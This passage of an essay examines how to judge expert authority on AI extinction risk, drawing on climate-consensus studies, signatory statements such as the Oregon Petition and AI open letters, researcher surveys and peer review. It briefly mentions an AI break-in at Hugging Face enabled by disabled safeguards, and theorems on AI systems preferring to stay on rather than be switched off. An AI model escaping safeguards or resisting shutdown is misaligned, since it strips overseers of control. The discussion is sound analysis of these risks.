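Some critics said the groups were badly drawn. Anderegg's team had assumed that the IPCC's authors were convinced, and three researchers had landed in both groups. Two of the three did not belong in the unconvinced group. A documentary had quoted one selectively, and the other withdrew his name from a letter as soon as he found it there. The team replied that the results were similar when they counted only people who had signed statements. Other critics wanted to count only specialists in detecting warming and tracing it to human activity. That would have shrunk the convinced group substantially but left almost nobody in the unconvinced one.

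Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig (2010), writing on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, had doubts about the data, which relied on citation statistics and probably included mix-ups between people with similar names. They still thought the resulting rankings looked reasonable.

A more damaging objection is that journals may refuse to publish dissenters. If they do, a short publication list shows that a researcher is unpopular but is weak evidence of incompetence. Anderegg and colleagues answered that nobody had produced data to support this, and that their figures came from Google Scholar, which includes journals that welcome dissenting papers. They also compared qualifications that don't depend on journal editors. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented doctorate in the natural sciences, against an estimated 5% of a sample of publishing climate scientists. This doesn't rule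 out some bias by editors, but it makes it unlikely that bias explains the whole gap in publications.

Aarstad objected that the dominant view among scientists might later prove wrong. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to Aarstad*, said that people have to manage the risk now and cannot wait to find out. That is a fair answer about policy, but in giving it they concede that the count measures credibility and not truth. Other complaints were about how the study treated people. The Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse* describes a letter in which Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff questioned labels such as "denier". The study named nobody, but some called it a blacklist, partly because one of its authors, Jim Prall, kept a public table of sceptics, *Skeptical Authors on Climate Science*.

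A later comparison points the same way. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, looked up 386 prominent contrarians in a large database of journals and found that only 224 had published anything in it. Those 224 had produced 3,367 articles between them, compared with 12,665 for 224 climate scientists. The second figure is a little unfair, because the scientists were the 224 most cited in their group. (In an *Author Correction* (2019), Petersen and colleagues removed individuals' names from their figures.)

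Anderegg's result holds up because researchers unconvinced of human-caused climate change are a small minority under both strict and loose definitions of climate expertise. The same method would help readers much less with AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about extinction risk, yet all three would rank near the top of any count of publications on neural networks, and it isn't clear that such publications are the right measure of expertise on that risk.

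### From outsiders' worry to a split among the pioneers

Ten years ago it was easier to present concern about human extinction from AI as a view from outside the field. The best-known case for it came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher and then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison carried weight because Ng, unlike Bostrom, built AI systems.

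Both sides of the debate were already relying on researchers' credentials. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from the same year, answered a list of sceptical researchers with a list of worried ones. The second list included only people who worked in AI and were either full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers or very well-respected scientists in industry.

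In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the main American AI society about when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni cited these results in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

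Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that he had criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys of AI researchers, then tried to refute him with another one, and had not addressed Bostrom's explanation of why superintelligent AI could be dangerous. Their most telling point, which AI Impacts quotes, was that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Because the survey asked about timing, Etzioni had counted one of the best-known researchers worried about AI risk as evidence that experts weren't worried.

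The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a timescale of 50 to 100 years. He denied that it was urgent, and AI systems at that time routinely failed an eighth-grade science test. They no longer do, so this is no longer a reason to wait.

Hinton also changed his mind because he came to expect machines smarter than people sooner. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought they were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio likewise brought his estimate forward after the release of ChatGPT, and he turned much of his research towards safety. In May 2023, both signed a short public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

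After that, nobody could accurately say that the concern came only from people who did not understand machine learning. Hinton and Bengio had changed their estimate of how soon very capable machines might arrive, and their experience qualified them to make that estimate. But the step from capable machines to extinction needs further argument, so their change of mind is better evidence that the view is respectable than that it is true.

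Critics who had relied on credentials now needed another argument, and LeCun offered one that still depends on the authority of people who build things. In 2024 he said that before anyone urgently works out how to control systems much smarter than us, we need the beginnings of a design for one smarter than a house cat. On this view, Hinton's prize is irrelevant because no one can yet be an expert on the safety of a machine that no one knows how to build.

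Some people worried about AI risk had begun to treat scepticism about it as a problem to be corrected. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) draws parallels between doubt about AI risk and other kinds of scientific scepticism, and suggests interventions that might reduce that doubt among AI researchers. This would be reasonable if the sceptics were rejecting something well established, but he is assuming the answer to a question that still divides the field.

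### Which expertise bears on extinction

Yampolskiy has a better argument about where expertise ends. He says AI researchers usually specialise in one branch of the subject, such as computer vision, and that this no more makes them experts on AI safety than writing software makes someone an expert on cybersecurity. This is the cardiologist argument again, but the relevant specialists were easy to identify for climate change. They are harder to identify for AI extinction risk, because the argument for it depends on several claims, and different specialists know about different ones.

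People who build AI systems are the best guides to what present systems can do and probably to what the next few will do. They should be able to judge claims like LeCun's that nobody has a design for really intelligent machines. They have less of an advantage in judging whether a much more capable system would try to take control from people, since nobody has built one. Safety researchers study that question directly, through theory and experiments on existing models, but they face the same difficulty of reasoning from weak systems to strong ones.

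Whether people could stop such a system is largely a security question. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the Hugging Face break-in to safeguards that OpenAI had switched off and to a route to the internet that its engineers had left open by mistake. Security specialists are well placed to judge how common such mistakes are and how much defences could improve. Whether companies would pay for those defences while racing their competitors is a question for economists and political scientists, and winning a Turing Award does not qualify someone to answer it.

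Good forecasters have learned to put sensible numbers on uncertain events and to revise them, which is the skill someone needs to put the risk of extinction at 10% rather than 1%. But forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within months or years, so their record is good evidence of their judgement on such questions and much weaker evidence of their judgement on an event without precedent.

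So nobody is an expert on the whole chain. This weakens both the sceptic's claim that only builders are entitled to an opinion and the worrier's appeal to Hinton's Nobel prize. Safety researchers at least study the question as a whole, but they shouldn't get the last word either, because most people who take up a career in preventing a catastrophe already think it is possible. Homeopaths know more about homeopathy than anyone else does, and nearly all of them believe in it. Safety research has much better methods than homeopathy, but agreement within any field can't count for much if belief is part of what brings people into it.

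### Does knowing more make researchers worry more?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out whether sceptical AI researchers know the arguments they reject. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

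Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Some 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's worry that systems with very different tasks will pursue the same subgoals, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. "Scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, was unfamiliar to 58%.

Respondents who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Squaring it shows that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

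Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, a reader should give less weight to an unworried AI researcher who has never studied the arguments. But people who already fear a catastrophe may also be more likely to read about it, learn the terms and become safety researchers. Their familiarity would then result from their concern and give a reader no reason to share it. A single survey can't separate these explanations because it doesn't show whether the familiarity or the concern came first.

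Two other results are weak evidence against blaming ignorance. Field had participants read a short passage, either Russell's account of the alignment problem or a news article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely moved, and he could not show that the passages had any effect. If lack of information were keeping people calm, Russell's account might have worried them a bit more, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test. Also, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. That is well over twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, so some researchers evidently accept the idea without knowing its name.

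The sample also limits what anyone can conclude. About one in ten people replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 reached the last part of the survey. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, about ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions.

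Even with that warning, the groups differ widely. On a scale where five means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Anderegg could tighten his definition of a climate expert and get the same answer, but in AI the answer depends heavily on the definition. A reader who counts only safety researchers will conclude that experts are alarmed, while one who counts only engineers in industry will conclude that experts lean towards thinking the danger is exaggerated.

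Respondents agreed somewhat more on the modest claim that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Across the whole sample, 77% thought so, and the average response was on the side of agreement in all three groups. But 43% thought those risks are overstated, so many respondents evidently think the danger is both worth working on and exaggerated.

### Are insiders worse judges?

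In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, contrary to the usual assumption that they are the ones to ask. He was writing after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, set off a new round of warnings, and after Evan Hubinger, who works there, followed with an estimate of at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade.

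Ball complains that the two men's jobs added nothing to what they said, though he doesn't accuse either of bad faith. Coxon explained the danger by pointing to the Hugging Face break-in, which anyone could have read about, and nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his number. Ball also thinks that insiders talk about AI agents as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus, which draws attention away from the companies that made them.

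Ball is just as unimpressed by prizes. Senator Bernie Sanders had told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when experts give such warnings, and he mentioned Hinton, a Nobel laureate. Ball replies that Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. He makes a similar point about optimists, citing Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, also a Nobel laureate, who has bewildered drug developers by forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

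These are good examples of experts straying outside their fields, but they don't show that insiders are less reliable about AI itself. Ball would have to compare insiders' record with outsiders' on the same questions to show that. The remark about consciousness is also weaker than it looks, because Hinton's account of how a system might take control requires only that it pursue a goal competently, not that it be conscious.

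Insiders see AI systems before the public does, and they know how carefully their employers test them. Ball's own account of the break-in depends on such knowledge, since someone with access to the facts had to reveal that the safeguards were off. If industry experience counted against a speaker, it would count against LeCun, who spent years at Meta, and Huang, who sells the chips. Bengio, who has spent most of his career at a university, would lose less credibility than either.

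Ball's criticism works better as advice about what to ask an insider. A reader can ask whether a warning or reassurance rests on knowledge from the speaker's job. An engineer who describes how an unreleased system behaved in tests is drawing on such knowledge. If he also gives a percentage for human extinction, he may be right, but he should have to explain how he got it, as anyone else would.

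## Signatory lists and expert surveys as evidence of support

Campaigners collect signatures because a thousand engineers who warn of extinction are harder to dismiss as eccentrics than one. A long list of qualified signatories is good evidence that a view has supporters in the field. It may also be evidence that the view is correct, depending on how the signatories came to hold it.

### When another name adds evidence

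Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him even if he were wrong, so an outsider who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if all four are repeating it.

Goldman shows this with the likelihood ratio. Suppose that X and Y both believe a hypothesis H, and write P(Y | X, H) for the probability that Y believes it given that X does and that H is true. Their joint support for H is then:

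[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) ÷ P(Y | X, not H)]

The part before the multiplication sign is the evidence from X's belief alone, and the rest is what Y's belief adds. If Y always agrees with X, both of Y's probabilities are 1, so Y multiplies the odds by 1 and adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add evidence, Y must be more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y might have run a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in X's reasoning and found none.

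In an invented example, the odds that a claim is true start out even. An expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so her endorsement multiplies those odds by four. Colleagues who judge the claim separately from one another then sign her statement.

| Who signs | Chance that each added person signs if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Total effect on the odds | Chance that the claim is true |
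|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert alone | – | – | × 4 | 80% |
| The expert and 100 followers | 100% | 100% | × 4 | 80% |
| The expert and 10 partly independent colleagues | 90% | 75% | × 25 | 96% |

Each colleague multiplies the odds by only 1.2, but ten together multiply the odds by about six. A second expert as good as the first, and fully independent of her, would raise the odds as much as seven or eight of these colleagues.

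A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. He also warns that experts who have not influenced each other may still not be independent, since people in the same field have often learned from the same person.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, his main point is that followers may have chosen their leader well. If sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record rely on her, others have a reason to rely on her too, because her followers may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology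 themselves.

Coady is right about followers who would trust a good forecaster and ignore a bad one, but Goldman's formula can allow for them. They are more likely to agree with a true forecast than a false one, so they are not what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors. Their trust is still limited as evidence, because it can only show that the forecaster is good, and however many people trust her, it can't justify more confidence in a forecast than her accuracy does.

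An example in Barnett's *Belief Dependence* shows this limit. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people all go by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker has no reason to side with the millions. On Barnett's account, agreement adds evidence only if the onlooker could not have predicted it. Someone who already knows that a signatory trusts Hinton on everything to do with AI gets no further evidence from seeing the signatory's name below Hinton's.

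Independence does not guarantee reliability either. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) examines Finnur Dellsén's proof that a consensus is more likely to be true when the experts decided autonomously. The proof assumes that autonomous and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a truth. Since dependent groups agree more often overall, this amounts to assuming that all their extra agreement is on falsehoods. Wright still values independence because experts who think for themselves criticize a hypothesis in more varied ways, as do experts with different training. The variety of the signatories therefore matters as well as their number.

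### The Oregon Petition

The best-known misleading list is about climate change. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began collecting signatures from Americans who rejected limits on greenhouse gases. With the petition, it sent a covering letter by Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and an article laid out like one from the Academy's journal. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

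More than 31,000 people signed the petition. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign, including engineers and doctors. Over ten million Americans qualified, so the signatories were about 0.3% of those eligible, and the organisers counted only 39 climatologists among them. In 2001 *Scientific American* sampled 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate-related subjects and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, one of whom was an active climate researcher. Six said they would not sign it again, three did not remember it, one had died and five did not reply.

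The wording also made it easier to collect signatures. Signatories denied that there was convincing evidence of "catastrophic" heating in the foreseeable future, which someone could do while accepting that people are warming the planet.

Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, tested how the petition affects readers. They asked 2,167 Americans to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, before and after showing them different messages. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree, and some saw the petition. Others also received an "inoculation", a warning about misinformation before they saw it. In the general version, participants were told that politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided. In the detailed version, they were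 also told that some of the petition's signatures were false, including Charles Darwin's, and that fewer than 1% of signatories had a background in climate science. Effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations.

| What participants saw | Change in estimated agreement (percentage points) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| The 97% figure | +20 | 1.23 |
| The petition | −9 | 0.48 |
| The 97% figure, then the petition | about 0 | – |
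| The 97% figure, the general warning, then the petition | +6 | 0.33 |
| The 97% figure, the detailed warning, then the petition | +13 | 0.75 |

The petition completely cancelled the effect of the true figure, but a detailed warning with facts about who had signed preserved about two-thirds of that effect. The detailed warning protected people better than general suspicion did.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker showed the petition to some of their roughly 400 American participants. It lowered acceptance of human-caused warming among supporters of free markets and raised it among opponents. Some participants had first read about tobacco companies' use of fake experts, illustrated by an old advertisement in which thousands of doctors vouched for a cigarette. This warning removed the polarising effect, even though it did not mention the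 petition. Neither team used a list about AI or tested whether such warnings also make people dismiss a list of real experts.

### Three statements about AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the statement that Hinton and Bengio signed. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers verified signatories by email and published only the names of people above a certain standing, because they thought this would give the statement more authority. They also labelled the AI scientists, so readers could distinguish them from other signatories such as Bill Gates and the musician Grimes.

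This list is much better than the Oregon Petition. Many signatories were leading researchers, and they came from rival companies and from universities in several countries, so they were unlikely to all be following one person. The organisers kept the text to 22 words to avoid disagreement among signatories, according to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*. The text gives no probability or date, so people who thought extinction very unlikely could sign alongside people who expected it. But it states the danger plainly, so nobody could sign it while thinking the idea absurd.

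The statement shows that concern about extinction has serious support within the field. It can't show how widespread that support is, because it doesn't record who declined to sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions the statement while arguing that there is a "broad consensus in the field" about catastrophic risk from AI, but hundreds of hand-picked names are not evidence of a consensus among many thousands of researchers.

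The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported that AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders had signed. Anyone could add a name online, and over 100,000 people did, so the total is almost no evidence of expert opinion. The signatories' mixed politics are not good evidence of it either, because Wright's argument for variety applies to people who can criticise a hypothesis from different angles, and neither Prince Harry nor Steve Bannon is known for work on AI. The demand was clearer than anything in the 2023 statement, but the reasons given ranged from economic obsolescence to extinction, so someone worried only about jobs could have signed.

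The third statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from people who work at AI companies. A copy from its first day, 28 July 2026, has 1,134 signatories, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The early list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, along with a recruiter and an account executive. Many people on it gave only their employer or the title "member of technical staff", and 267 were anonymous, so a reader cannot work out what share had relevant expertise, though the share was clearly far higher than in the Oregon Petition.

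It is harder to judge whether the signatories made up their minds independently. Anthropic employees made up 47% of the early list. Their chief executive had signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. By Andrew Trask's rough count, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the staff at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Colleagues at Anthropic may have influenced one another, or worried people may be more likely to work there. In either case, 500 signatures from one company are weaker evidence of support than 500 from 50 companies.

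At least some signatories had thought it through for themselves. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed simply because he agreed with it. Seventy people on the early list left comments, and the ones thezvi quotes disagree with each other, so they don't sound like followers of a guru. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks companies must coordinate to slow down if people are to survive. His colleague Vie McCoy opposes stopping, and Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary.

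The signatories could all sign because the statement asks only for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls its language careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction, objects especially to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspects the public will think of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while signatories are thinking of human extinction. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but defends it as necessary to get so many people to sign. That is a reasonable compromise for a campaign, but it makes the list weak evidence about extinction risk. The list shows that over a thousand insiders want society to be able to slow AI down, but not how many of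 them fear extinction.

### What surveys add

Unlike a signatory list, a survey records disagreement. Respondents also answer privately, so they are under less pressure to agree with a boss or a famous colleague. The best-known survey of AI researchers ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its leader in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2022 survey went to about 4,270 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 17% replied. In 2023 the organisers widened it to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%.

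As with Field's survey, worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the results may have leaned towards alarm, and other critics object that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Self-selection could have a large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% to a very similar question, compared with the researchers' 5%. But the audience also differed from the researchers in other ways, and the survey's organisers tried to limit self-selection by saying little about its content in the invitation.

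However, bias can't explain away the worried group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38% of respondents in 2023 saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have disagreed, the worried group would still be about 6% of everyone invited, or roughly a thousand published researchers. That is a real minority within the field, and its true share is probably larger.

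Surveys that seem to show little expert concern about extinction have usually asked a different question. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts that 3% with the overwhelming majority who point to nearer-term harms. But a researcher who worries most about disinformation may also worry about extinction.

A survey can also mislead in the other direction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. But a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and that is far less severe than extinction. The study also used the Delphi method, in which experts typically see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own, so their agreement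 is weaker evidence than agreement among 272 people who answered separately.

AI researchers' views on what to do about the danger may be shifting. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People can want that because of job losses or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show that most of them fear extinction. But if it holds for the whole field, researchers who want to continue at full speed are now the minority.

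## Peer review and where an argument is published

Signatures and surveys can show how many researchers hold a view, but not whether anyone has checked the argument for it. To find out, readers often look to peer review, in which a journal or conference has specialists assess a paper before publishing it.

### What peer review checks

An editor usually sends a manuscript to at least two specialists, who stay anonymous so that they can be frank. They consider whether the methods suit the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the authors know the earlier research. Then they advise the editor to publish the paper, reject it or ask for changes. They rarely repeat the experiments, and they mostly have to trust that the data are real.

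*Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) cites evidence that peer reviewers usually detect some of the errors in a manuscript and that reviewed papers report their research better. But it also cites complaints that some reviewers oppose unconventional theories, which is a problem for anyone using peer review to judge a dissenter.

Hilda Bastian, who has worked on several medical journals, objects to calling reviewed papers "validated" or "confirmed". She points out in *What's Wrong With How We Talk About Preprints?* (PLOS Blogs) that only further studies can confirm a result, and that editors may publish a paper even if the reviewers did not recommend it.

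### What readers make of the label

A preprint is a research paper released before, or without, peer review. Wingen and colleagues tested whether non-scientists trust preprints less. They described five findings from psychology and economics, telling some participants that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles and others that they came from preprints. All five had in fact appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so any difference in the ratings was due to the label. The table gives the average credibility ratings out of seven.

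| Participants | What the preprint group learned about peer review | Reviewed articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 Germans | Nothing | 4.24 | 4.09 |
| 466 Americans | Nothing | 4.73 | 4.58 |
| 113 German students | A full explanation | 4.15 | 3.67 |
| 727 Americans, in four groups | Only that preprints are not peer reviewed | 4.65 | 4.42 |
| | A short explanation from the preprint's authors | 4.65 | 4.39 |
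| | A short explanation from no named source | 4.65 | 4.31 |

The gaps in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. People given the short explanation read that independent researchers normally evaluate a paper's quality and recommend for or against publication, and that this paper had not been through that process. The explanation lowered trust in preprints by only about a third of a point, and a statement that nobody had reviewed them lowered it almost as much.

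Even this probably overstates how much attention ordinary readers pay, because Wingen and colleagues kept only people who could say how the findings had been published. In the second experiment, 277 of the 753 Americans they recruited could not say, even after a second chance to read the text.

News readers seem to care even less about peer review. Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2023), in *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, gave 415 American adults a news report about a Covid vaccine study. Some versions described the study as a preprint that outside experts had not yet evaluated. This made no difference to how certain the science seemed or how much people trusted the scientists and the article. When asked what "preprint" meant, about 10% gave one of its defining features, such as the lack of peer review, and another 15% said that the evidence was preliminary.

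In *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, the same team (Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2025) tested a more explicit label on 431 adults and 837 students, and both groups noticed it. The students took it as a sign that the science was less certain. The adults did not, and those who noticed it most tended to think the science was more certain. Neither group trusted the scientists or the article any less. In a related study described by Bastian, some people thought a preprint was a complete and credible journal article that had not yet come out in print, which may explain the adults' reaction.

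*Using Preprint Sources in Science News* (Price, 2025) summarises another of the team's experiments, in which people who noticed the preprint label trusted the scientists and the reporting more, perhaps because the disclosure seemed honest. Among Republicans, though, the label reduced trust when it made the science seem uncertain.

According to the University of Georgia, the researchers advise journalists to explain peer review briefly and warn that a preprint's findings may change. Bastian thinks journalists should instead vet a preprint before reporting it. Her advice seems better, because a warning that most readers misunderstand does little to protect them. None of these experiments used research on AI.

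### A bad paper in a reviewed journal

Peer review can mislead even people who understand it, as a paper on climate history shows. In January 2003 the journal *Climate Research* published a review by two astronomers, Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, of more than 240 earlier studies. They concluded that the twentieth century was probably not the warmest of the past thousand years. *Global Warming Skeptics Are Facing Storm Clouds* (Regalado, 2003) reports that White House officials replaced Michael Mann's hockey-stick graph with the paper in a draft government report on the environment, and that Senator James Inhofe cited the paper in a speech against limits on emissions.

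Mann and 11 colleagues published a rebuttal that July. They objected, among other things, that Soon and Baliunas had treated unusually wet or dry periods as evidence of medieval warmth, although rainfall is a poor guide to temperature.

Clare Goodess, one of the journal's editors, had already received complaints from leading specialists. *Stormy Times for Climate Research* (Goodess 2003) explains that the journal's ten editors worked independently and that authors could choose which one handled their paper. Soon and Baliunas's editor, Chris de Freitas, had often attacked mainstream climate science in the New Zealand press, as Scientific American's *Politics in Peer Review?* reports. Three earlier papers he handled had also raised concerns. But he had sent this one to four reviewers, none of whom recommended rejecting it, and the publisher concluded that the review had been done properly.

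The newly appointed editor-in-chief, Hans von Storch, wrote an editorial criticising the journal's handling of the paper. He resigned when the publisher refused to print the editorial unless every editor agreed to it. Goodess and three other editors also resigned, which left the journal with half its editors. The publisher then conceded that the paper's evidence did not convincingly support its conclusions and that the journal should have asked for revisions.

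The affair also gave contrarians a reason to dismiss peer review when it counted against them. In an email that hackers released in 2009, Mann wrote that sceptics had found a way round the criticism that they did not publish in reviewed journals: "take over a journal!" He suggested that climate scientists should stop regarding *Climate Research* as legitimate, and perhaps stop submitting papers to it or citing it. Skeptical Science notes that contrarians used the email to argue that climate scientists had hijacked peer review. An official inquiry found no evidence for this, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejected its verdict.

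Mann had good reason to distrust the journal, but a boycott could lead researchers to overlook sound papers in it. The journal a paper appears in can therefore make a weak paper look credible or a sound one look suspect. In this case, an outsider could have learned much more from what happened after publication, when a dozen specialists explained what was wrong with the paper and half the journal's editors left.

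### Arguments that grew up outside journals

The case for AI catastrophe developed mostly in books and online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, argued it in essays and in 2009 founded LessWrong, which became a main forum for discussing it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published by Oxford University Press, which has academics assess its manuscripts, and he had published part of the argument in a philosophy journal two years earlier. But the best-known recent version, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a book for the general public.

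Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has done much to promote concern about AI. Its members often publish on their own blogs and forums, where criticism comes only after publication and few commenters are specialists. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this lets weak work escape proper testing. Foundations sometimes pay experts to review a report beforehand, but these reviewers cannot stop publication, and the writer is usually told who they are, which discourages bluntness.

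Thorstad says that scholars see people without the usual credentials expressing great confidence that AI could soon kill everyone, and conclude that the work isn't worth reading. As evidence that conventional review does better, he cites a study of four leading economics journals, in which the papers referees liked most later got more citations. That is some evidence that referees recognise good work, although wrong papers can also be influential.

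On a 2023 podcast, the economist Tyler Cowen challenged Yudkowsky and the forums to produce a mathematical model of existential risk ("X-risk") from AI, a challenge discussed in the forum thread *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. Cowen said that nobody had produced one in about 20 years of serious discussion, and that long online essays merely piled up arguments and made people anxious. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) criticized pessimists for wanting to stop a major technology without anything like the body of reviewed research that supports arguments about climate change.

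### How good the replies are

In reply to Cowen, forum users pointed to several existing models, including Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's. Cotra's model estimates when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world, and Davidson's estimates how quickly it might improve, but neither gives the chance that it would then kill people. Joe Carlsmith came closer in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides the argument into six premises. He gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this to over 10%. Critics can identify exactly which premise they dispute, but the probabilities are still his own judgements.

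Some peer-reviewed mathematics also bears on the argument. At NeurIPS in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues presented theorems about when an ideal decision-maker would seek power. In a much simplified example, a system can reach four final outcomes, one by letting itself be switched off and three by staying on. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, there is a three in four chance that it does best by staying on. The more outcomes staying on makes possible, the closer that chance gets to certainty. This supports Hinton's worry about subgoals, but only under strong assumptions. Developers do not choose goals at random, and real systems do not pursue them perfectly.

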